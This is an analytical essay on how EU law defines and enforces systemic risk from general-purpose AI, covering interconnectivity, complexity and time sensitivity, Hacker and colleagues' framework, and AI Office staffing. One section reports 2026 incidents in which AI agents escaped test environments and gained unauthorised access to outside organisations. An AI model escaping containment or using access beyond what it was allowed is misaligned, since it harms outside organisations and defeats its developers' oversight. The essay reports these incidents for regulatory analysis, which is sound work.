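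Under the same draft, signatories were also to consider single points of failure that arise when a whole system relies on a few models, which is almost exactly the danger that the interconnectivity criterion targets. The next draft and the final Code omit this item, although both still mention risks to critical infrastructure, which could include it.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, put six considerations in a single list, although they did not carry equal weight. Under a separate measure, signatories were to add further risks only if these were specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The final Code kept that condition but was clearer, because it made the hierarchy explicit by dividing the list into essential and contributing characteristics.

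The third draft also removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess. Its drafters explained that some risks they had considered were serious but better addressed elsewhere, for example in the Act's rules for AI systems, data protection law or the Digital Services Act.

In a smaller change to time sensitivity, the final Code describes high-velocity harm as potentially outpacing mitigations, whereas both drafts also mentioned decision-making. The earlier wording was better because deciding what to do takes up much of the time in many responses. All three versions also require the harm to appear rapidly, which excludes slow harms that still develop faster than the response to them.

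### The framework of Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh

Hacker and colleagues propose a different set of criteria, based on definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and complexity science:

- the scale and scope of the expected damage
- collective harm that exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals
- harm that may be irreversible
- complexity, including interconnectedness, which lets failures spread in ways nobody can fully predict

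None of these criteria depends on how advanced a model is. The framework also distinguishes four levels at which systemic risk can arise, so it covers dangers that no single model contains. At the single-model level, hundreds of products inherit the same fault from one model, such as bias that affects hiring, lending and content moderation at once. At the multi-model level, several models fail together, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data.

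The other two levels concern what surrounds a model. When a company builds a model into a large platform, the platform can spread the model's output to millions of people. Hacker and colleagues' example is the chatbot Grok, which produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. When a public institution or a bank relies on a model, the model can shape the institution's decisions for years. Predictive policing, for example, can send more officers to the areas where past policing was heaviest.

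They then apply the Digital Services Act (DSA), the AI Act and their own framework to three cases. The table gives their conclusions.

| Case | DSA | AI Act | Their framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination at scale | Systemic, and the law names it | Systemic, though the evidence is mixed | Systemic |
| Hallucination (false output) | Systemic when it occurs on a very large platform or search engine | Doubtful | Generally systemic |
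| Environmental effects | Arguably systemic, through health and fundamental rights | Systemic | Systemic |

Hallucination is the clearest example of the problem with the AI Act's gate. Advanced models tend to make fewer false statements than older ones. One study that Hacker and colleagues cite found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. A risk that shrinks as models improve is hard to describe as specific to the most advanced ones. But an advanced model's mistakes may be more convincing, and people may be more likely to act on them. Hacker and colleagues call this a "narrow road" to recognition under the Act.

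They argue that discrimination by the most advanced models does more damage partly because more people use and trust those models. This is reasonable, but it depends as much on the models' reach as on their capabilities. The same argument could also make hallucination or the dosing error count as systemic, so it is unclear why only discrimination should comfortably meet the criteria.

The environmental case exposes a gap in the paper's framework. The paper argues that AI's energy and water use is large in scale and harms people collectively, and that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. All of this applies to cement works and airlines too. If a high score on general features of harm is enough, nearly every large industry poses systemic risk, and the term no longer helps a regulator choose between risks. The criteria seem to need a further condition about how a failure in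 AI itself disrupts a system that people depend on.

Hacker and colleagues do not say how to combine their four criteria. In their analysis, every test case meets all four, so requiring every criterion and accepting any one would give the same result. The choice would matter if a model that most European banks use for payments failed for two days. The failure would have great scale and complexity, but customers might recover all their money. A regulator who required irreversibility would then exclude the failure, while one who treated irreversibility as a reason for greater concern would not.

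The framework excludes isolated incidents. ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children, which seriously harmed him, but Hacker and colleagues would not call such errors systemic if they remained rare.

### The case for concentrating on frontier models

The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter defend a narrow approach in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In their view, the core of the Act's definition is that the risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

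The chairs worried that the Act's compute threshold would eventually cover too many models. By some estimates, hundreds would exceed it within a few years. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, already lists GPT-4, a model from 2023, in the systemic-risk category. The chairs wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or add measures of capability, and to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

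Limited staffing is a strong practical argument for this. The chairs supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. The unit would then have ten people per provider if it supervised ten providers, but only one person for every two models if it had to examine 200. That would be far too few to check a company's tests or its security against theft.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* suggested that detailed assessment matters most when a model's capabilities and effects are uncertain, and less when similar models have already been used without significant harm. People have little experience of what a new frontier model can do, whereas some of an older model's faults have had time to appear.

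But long safe use is good evidence only if people keep using the model the same way. In the dosing example, the danger appeared when wholesalers connected the model to their ordering software, which could happen years after its release. Other laws might cover that connection, as the third draft assumed, but the ordering software could easily fall outside all of them.

Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to limit the heaviest duties to some models, such as sparing small companies, giving firms a clear rule or saving enforcement resources. But they object to placing that limit inside the definition of systemic risk. Keeping it out of the definition seems the right way to resolve the dispute. A law could then recognise the wholesalers' dependence on an ordinary model as systemic and impose a duty to keep a backup, without making the provider run tests designed for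 frontier models.

### Four systems under four rules

The next table applies the four rules to four invented systems. Every score is an assumption on a scale from 0 to 10, and a system meets a criterion if it scores at least 6. The weighted score gives each criterion equal weight and also has a threshold of 6. To pass the gate, a system must run on one of the most advanced general-purpose models and meet at least one criterion. This simplifies the EU approach, since the Code classifies individual risks, not whole systems.

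The hospital tool runs on the hospital's own computers. The general assistant runs on one of the most advanced models and has more than 100 million users and many products built on it. The biology model resembles ESM3 and has few users. It has two rows because its scores depend on whether the assessment includes an epidemic that someone might cause with its help. The trading agent runs on a small specialised model, and many investment funds use it.

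| System | Interconnectivity | Complexity | Time sensitivity | All three | Any one | Average | Capability gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed hospital tool | 1 | 2 | 8 | No | Yes | No (3.7) | No |
| General assistant | 9 | 7 | 5 | No | Yes | Yes (7.0) | Yes |
| Biology model, own links only | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | No | No (1.0) | No |
| Biology model, with epidemic | 2 | 8 | 9 | No | Yes | Yes (6.3) | No |
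| Trading agent | 8 | 9 | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes (8.7) | No |

The rules agree only on the biology model without the epidemic. If any one criterion is enough, the hospital tool qualifies, purely because ward staff have little time to correct a mistake. If all three are required, the general assistant doesn't qualify, because its time-sensitivity score is based on the assumption that its provider can correct most faults centrally before they do much harm. It would qualify if that score were 6 instead of 5, so the decision about a product with 100 million users depends on one uncertain point.

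The capability gate fails most clearly on the trading agent, which all the other rules include. If one copy sells, the others may follow within seconds, and the price can collapse before anybody understands why. But the agent runs on an ordinary model, so the gate excludes it regardless of its scores. Financial regulators have other powers over funds and exchanges, which makes this gap less serious than it looks in the table. A similar agent that bought medicines for hospitals might have no such regulator.

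The average is fairly sensible here, but its result for the biology model is fragile because it depends on how the scores are combined. If interconnectivity counted double, the model's score with the epidemic would fall from 6.3 to 5.3, below the threshold. Multiplying the three scores and taking the cube root gives 5.2, also below the threshold.

Requiring a minimum score for interconnectivity might work better than requiring one for capability. Suppose a system had to score at least 6 for interconnectivity and at least 6 for either complexity or time sensitivity. The assistant and the trading agent would qualify, but the hospital tool would not. The biology model would also fail, even with the epidemic taken into account. The rule therefore needs a separate, capability-based route for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. Two routes make a law longer, but they fit the evidence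 better than a single score for both crowded markets and dangerous laboratory techniques.

The proposed gate would still miss the national ordering program from the start of this section if the program's effects were strictly proportionate and staff could respond before the harm grew. A regulator could fix this by treating extreme dependence as enough by itself to make a risk systemic, for example when more than half of a country's supply of an essential drug relies on one system that nobody can replace in time.

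### Are the three criteria independent?

The more the criteria overlap, the less it matters whether a regulator requires a system to meet all three or at least one. Suppose 20% of 1,000 systems meet each criterion. If the criteria are independent, about 8 systems meet all three and 488 meet at least one. If the same 200 systems meet every criterion, both rules select those 200.

The three criteria partly overlap, because a new link can raise all three scores. Suppose a provider connects its AI assistant to a payment network, which raises interconnectivity by 3 points. The assistant's payments now change the balances it reads before making more payments. This feedback loop raises complexity by 2. The payments also go through in seconds, which raises time sensitivity by 2. The average score rises by 2.3 points, but it would rise by only 1 if the connection counted only under interconnectivity.

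Some of that increase is justified, because a connection that creates a feedback loop and spreads mistakes faster is more dangerous than one that does neither. But the score becomes misleading when an assessor assumes, without separate evidence, that a well-connected system must also be complex and fast, because the assessor then counts the same fact three times.

Complexity and time sensitivity scores can change even when the links between systems stay the same. If a clerk approves the wholesalers' orders once a day, the ordering software spreads mistakes much more slowly. If each hospital has a fixed monthly quota, hospitals cannot hoard and the feedback loop disappears. These two criteria therefore add information that interconnectivity doesn't provide, as long as assessors measure them using evidence such as stress tests and timed exercises.

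Time sensitivity is harder to separate from interconnectivity than complexity is. How fast harm grows often depends on the number of links, while response time depends much more on the provider's staff and equipment. A regulator who has already counted the links could reduce the overlap by scoring only response time under time sensitivity, but would then give the same score to a slow fault and a fast one with the same response time.

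The characteristics in the Code of Practice overlap as well. The gate requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and such a risk will nearly always increase with a model's capabilities, which is the first contributing characteristic. A single faulty update that crashes millions of computers within an hour has both high velocity and asymmetric impact. The overlap does little harm now because the Code does not add the characteristics up, but it would matter if the AI Office turned the list into a score.

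Another way to avoid double counting is to estimate the harm directly instead of adding scores. Suppose a fault initially affects 0.5% of a country's prescriptions, and that share doubles every 2 hours as products copy each other's records. The fault reaches 32% of prescriptions if the response takes 12 hours, but 4% if it takes 6. A regulator with a 10% limit would classify the risk as systemic only in the first case.

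This calculation counts the links once, through the starting share and the rate of growth. Complexity affects whether the doubling would continue, speed up or stop, which a stress test could help to determine. The method needs better data than a score does, and a small error in the doubling time can change the result. If the number doubled every 3 hours instead of every 2, a 12-hour response would limit the fault to 8% of prescriptions, and the system would fall below the threshold. A regulator should therefore calculate the result for a range of growth rates and look more closely at any system that crosses the threshold at some of them.

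## Obstacles to applying the criteria

How far a fault spreads depends on which products use a model, what those products can do and how quickly somebody can stop them. The AI Act classifies the model, which is the same in every product. This makes interconnectivity, complexity and time sensitivity hard to apply under the Act as it stands.

### One model in different products

Suppose a model gets one answer in 10,000 wrong, and three businesses use it.

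| Use | Answers a day | Wrong answers a day | Likely result of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe website | 1,000,000 | 100 | A spoiled dinner |
| Ordering software for most of a country's drug wholesalers | 20,000 | 2 | Possibly a national shortage |
| The same software, with a clerk who checks every unusually large order | 20,000 | 2 | A short delay while the clerk corrects the order |

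Only the second use is plausibly systemic. Assessing the model alone would give the same result for all three uses, and ranking them by number of errors would put the recipe website first. The last two uses differ because of the clerk, but the model's provider probably doesn't know the clerk exists.

Carey warns that companies could exploit the gap between the Act's rules for models and its rules for products by putting a powerful model into a product that the Act treats as minimal-risk. The Act imposes only limited duties on such products, mostly about transparency.

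Carey also suggests that any product containing a model with systemic risk necessarily takes on that risk. The recipe website shows that this rule is too broad. The rule would also miss the wholesalers' software if that software ran on a model without systemic risk.

A regulator could instead assess the model for faults that every product built on it inherits, and separately assess the products on which essential services depend. The main drawback, which Carey also raises, is the burden on small firms. If 2,000 businesses build on a model and each spends 50 hours on an assessment, the total is 100,000 hours. If only the 40 that support an essential service have to do it, the total is 2,000 hours. That burden seems reasonable, but someone would first have to identify those 40 businesses.

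The choice of what to assess can split responsibility for one product. For example, the DSA covers ChatGPT as a search engine, while the AI Act covers the models behind it. A business that builds on OpenAI's models does not automatically take on ChatGPT's status under the DSA, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation*. An expert quoted by Jahangir expects that if a social network added a chatbot that qualified for designation, that designation would apply only to the chatbot.

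Under a recital of the AI Act meant to avoid duplicate work, a provider whose model is part of a very large platform or search engine can usually rely on the DSA risk assessment, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the assessment considers how the model and the platform make each other's risks worse. For example, a false answer that would reach a few people in a chat could reach millions if a platform's algorithm recommended it.

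Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the two Commission teams responsible for these laws connect their risk assessments and share one risk matrix (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). This would be cheap and require no new law, but it would not help with the wholesalers' software, which perhaps neither team is monitoring.

### Who knows about the links

No organization in the drug-supply example knows the whole chain. The model's provider knows only that a software firm sends it 20,000 requests a day. The software firm knows that its customers are wholesalers, but not that the hospitals they supply hold only four days' stock. The hospitals know their stock and their wholesaler, but not the software. A regulator could question all of them, get honest answers, and still not learn that the country's drug supply depends on one model.

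| Source of information | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registers kept by essential services | Which services share a model, before anything fails | Entries go out of date, and a vendor may not name its model |
| Regular reports from model providers | How many people and businesses use a model directly | The reports stop at the provider's own customers |
| Incident reports | Which links have actually carried harm | The information comes after the harm |
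| Requests from a regulator | Details that no routine report contains | Officials must already know whom and what to ask |

The EU has made the most progress on the last two. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

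These channels work best for faults that somebody has noticed. A software firm can report that a model confuses micrograms with milligrams, but it has no reason to report that its competitor uses the same model, and may not know that it does. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the AI Office presented a review of recent AI incidents to its advisory forum in November. Such reviews can reveal patterns across companies, but only among failures that have already happened.

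Registers like those in EU financial regulation are the best remedy, but somebody has to keep them up to date. Suppose 1,000 hospitals, utilities and wholesalers each use five AI products for essential tasks, which makes 5,000 entries. If a tenth of the products change models each month, 500 entries need updating every month. The customers may not notice the changes. A rule requiring vendors to tell these customers when they change the underlying model would make tracking the changes the job of the companies that know about them.

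A central register would also create a security risk, because a list of every essential service that depends on a particular model would be very useful to an attacker choosing a target. The regulator would have to protect the list and probably could not publish it, so outside researchers would have difficulty checking the regulator's conclusions.

Registers and incident data are most useful together. A register might show that 60 hospitals use a model, but not whether they could manage without it. If the model went offline for an afternoon and only three hospitals had to postpone treatment, the regulator would know which links to examine first. However, one short outage cannot show what would happen in a longer one.

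### Classifying a model before anyone uses it

Before its release, a model has no customers and so almost no links to measure. But many precautions are easiest to take at that point. For example, wholesalers could easily require a clerk to approve the model's outputs before they connect their software to it. A year later, they might have to hire and train staff to do a job they had abolished.

Carey points out that the AI Act has a similar problem with capabilities, because nobody can fully establish what a model can do until people have used it. Links are even harder to assess, because a provider can test a model's skill at chemistry in advance but not whether a software firm will later win contracts with every wholesaler in the country.

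A regulator could decide in two stages. Before release, it would classify the model provisionally by its capabilities and the tools the provider plans to give it. After release, it would reassess the model whenever dependence on it passed a set level, such as when a fifth of a country's supply of an essential medicine relied on it. The Commission can already designate a model after its release, so the second stage would not be entirely new.

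This would make providers' duties less predictable, because they could grow when a customer signed a large contract, even if the model had not changed. It would be fairer to put most of the new duties, such as keeping a backup, on the customer that created the dependence, and to give the provider time to adapt.

Reassessment would also need to determine when a model should leave the systemic-risk category. Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem" in the AI Act. As better models appear, an older one can lose its systemic-risk status even though its risks and uses have not changed. A rule based on dependence would keep the older model in the category until its customers had moved elsewhere.

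### The agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents connected to outside organisations in ways their developers had not intended. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and breached the model library Hugging Face. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

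A measure of interconnectivity based on customers or planned connections would have given these tests a score near zero. For a model under test, a regulator should also ask what it could reach if the barriers failed and how quickly staff would notice, though both answers will be rough. A test environment with no outside connections would be safer, but it would be poorly suited to studying how an agent behaves on the open internet.

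It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that the tests were outside the law, even though they affected outsiders. Others say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, a view Bloomberg attributed to people familiar with the matter (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

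The lawyers have a good argument from the text, because the exemption covers testing and both incidents happened during tests. The argument would be weaker for any model that was already on sale at the time. The Act also requires providers to notify the Commission of some models before they are finished, so its drafters clearly did not intend every duty to begin at release. And research is usually exempted because it affects nobody outside the laboratory, but these tests did affect people outside it.

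The Act excludes "testing in real-world conditions" from the exemption. That phrase doesn't describe an escape well, because the Act uses it for planned trials of a product in its intended setting. Even planned trials can be hard to classify. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on HealthManagement, suggests that running a medical AI system on site only for technical checks may still count as development. If a hospital let the dosing tool run silently on a ward, whether the Act applied might therefore depend on what the hospital did with the results.

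The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company by 6 December 2026. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, a year after the duties on providers took effect, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Both companies then gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises.

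On 9 October, the Commission's panel of scientific experts held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). That day, EU tech chief Henna Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

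In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. A decision would help settle how far the Act applies to testing, but OpenAI disclosed its breach before the Commission's powers began, which could complicate the case.

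Legislators could settle the question sooner by requiring secure test environments for every model above the compute threshold, whether or not it is on sale. A small university group would keep its exemption, but the largest developers would have to show they could contain an agent and detect an escape. This would slow research at these companies, including safety research. An exemption that ended only when a test went wrong would be worse, because researchers would not know in advance which rules applied to them.

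### Uncertainty as a legal category

Even a regulator with complete information would still have to say what the law means by "systemic risk". Carey argues that the AI Act has made uncertainty a permanent part of the law instead of reducing it. Lawmakers did not know what harm the most capable models might cause. In Carey's account, they used "systemic risk" as a placeholder for that uncertainty, creating a flexible legal category that others would have to define.

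One obstacle is that courts and regulators need expert knowledge to apply the category, but researchers are still developing that knowledge. Carey compares this with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which aimed to protect fish stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned this approach because catching the larger fish could weaken the stock's genes. An AI rule based on today's understanding of cascades could become outdated in the same way.

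The Act's flexibility adds to the problem. The Commission can change the compute threshold, but it must base any change on models that already exist. Companies therefore can't tell what the rule will become, even though they know how it may change.

Finally, the Act leaves much of the meaning of systemic risk to a code of practice that AI companies helped to shape. Carey worries that such a process favours risks that engineers can measure. For example, a draft of the code let providers choose whether to consider risks to fundamental rights, but required them to consider other risks.

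Carey is right that the compute threshold shows very little about which harms the law is meant to prevent. But Carey's claim that it provides no certainty is too strong, because a company that has used 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows that it must notify the Commission. Interconnectivity, complexity and time sensitivity describe the harm much better, but a company would find it harder to tell in advance whether it was covered.

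Experts may also disagree about whether a risk is systemic. Hacker and colleagues describe what Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call the "convergence problem", which is that different disciplines can legitimately model systemic risk in incompatible ways, and neither regulators nor companies have a principled way to choose between the results. In the dosing example, an engineer might find an error rate of one in a million and call the risk small. An economist might find that all wholesalers depend on the model and call the risk systemic. A lawyer might accept both findings and still doubt that anyone could have foreseen the shortage.

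More data would not necessarily resolve the experts' disagreement, because they are answering different questions. A law could specify which question matters for each decision. For example, the economist's analysis might determine who needs a backup supplier, and the engineer's might determine whether the model needs more testing. Some of those choices would be arbitrary, but companies could at least see and dispute them.

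The Act's wording also leaves room for disagreement, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on "the Union market". This could mean only economic effects, in which case large-scale discrimination might not qualify if it did little commercial damage. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market, but they concede that the wording is not conclusive. The DSA has no such condition, although it is based on the same article of the EU treaties.

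### Who should choose the criteria

Palumbo raises a constitutional concern about how much political discretion the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) delegate through their vagueness, and to whom. An official who decides that a gradual loss of medical skills matters less than a sudden power cut is making a political choice as well as a technical one. Financial regulators have relatively explicit mandates and sets of indicators for systemic risk, but Palumbo worries that the AI Act and the DSA have a weaker democratic basis.

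EU law limits what the Commission can decide alone. Carey explains that it can use delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, to update the compute threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII, but cannot change essential elements of the Act. It could therefore probably add a measure of dependence to the annex, but not remove the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, because that is part of the definition. That change would have to be made by the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

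This division of labour seems sensible for the three criteria too. Elected legislators would choose the criteria and decide which harms matter most, and the Commission would set and update the figures. But it would be slow, given that the Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force.

### Fixed thresholds or open standards

A fixed threshold might impose extra duties on the provider of any model with more than 10,000 business users. An open standard might require any provider that essential services depend on to be able to stop a fault before it causes more harm than those services can absorb. The standard is harder to check but closer to the law's purpose.

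Open standards also work better for unforeseen developments. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, more than a year and a half after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal classified AI by use, which did not suit a model with thousands of possible uses, so legislators had to add a new category during the negotiations. A standard based on the ability to stop faults would have applied to ChatGPT from the start, regardless of use. It would also be harder to game than a threshold, because a company could not escape it by staying just below a number.

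Carey, drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, writes that detailed rules give certainty but are too rigid to let regulators adapt to events that nobody predicted, and that vaguer rules leave companies unable to anticipate what regulators will demand. Large companies can pay lawyers to argue about what "able to stop a fault" means, while a small company may avoid selling to hospitals.

The best compromise is probably an open standard with a few fixed presumptions. For example, the law could presume that a provider meets the standard if, in a yearly exercise, it finds and removes a planted fault within an hour. The regulator could rebut the presumption with evidence that real faults spread faster. Published decisions, with reasons, would gradually show other companies what to expect. The first few companies would face most of the uncertainty, and the regulator would need enough staff to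 examine each case properly.

### The staff to do it

The AI Office has few staff for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. In October, Uuk cited a New York Times figure of about 40 for the safety unit, well under half of the 100 that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted.

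The Commission has proposed 38 additional enforcement posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

The table roughly estimates what case-by-case assessment would require. It assumes that a full assessment takes one person a year and that half of the staff are free to do assessments. Carey reports that about 25 models had exceeded the compute threshold in 2025, so the table compares assessing 25 models once each with assessing ten important uses of each model.

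| Task | Time with 38 staff | Time with 160 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 25 models | 1.3 years | 4 months |
| 250 uses of those models | 13 years | 3 years |

Thirteen years is too long, since most of the models would be obsolete before anyone assessed them. Officials could instead spend two days screening each of the 250 uses. This would take about 2.3 person-years and leave time for about 16 full assessments in the same year. But they would miss any dangerous use that looked harmless during screening, and non-linear effects are especially easy to overlook in a quick check.

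Outside experts can add knowledge but little labour. The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). If each member gave ten days a year, the panel would add the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff. Its most useful role is probably to issue alerts, which need a simple majority of the panel and can lead to designation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

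Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should focus on the few providers of the most capable models, much as the Code's chairs have argued. That would leave nobody at the office to examine an ordinary model that a country's drug supply depends on.

Sector regulators could take on much of that work. A medicines regulator already knows the wholesalers, and could ask which AI products they use and how long they could manage without them. The AI Office would then need to test only the models that several regulators had identified as important. This would cost less than building one large office, but the sector regulators would need some training in AI. They would also have to share their registers. Without shared registers, the medicines regulator and the energy regulator could each approve a backup plan that relied on the same spare capacity at one provider.
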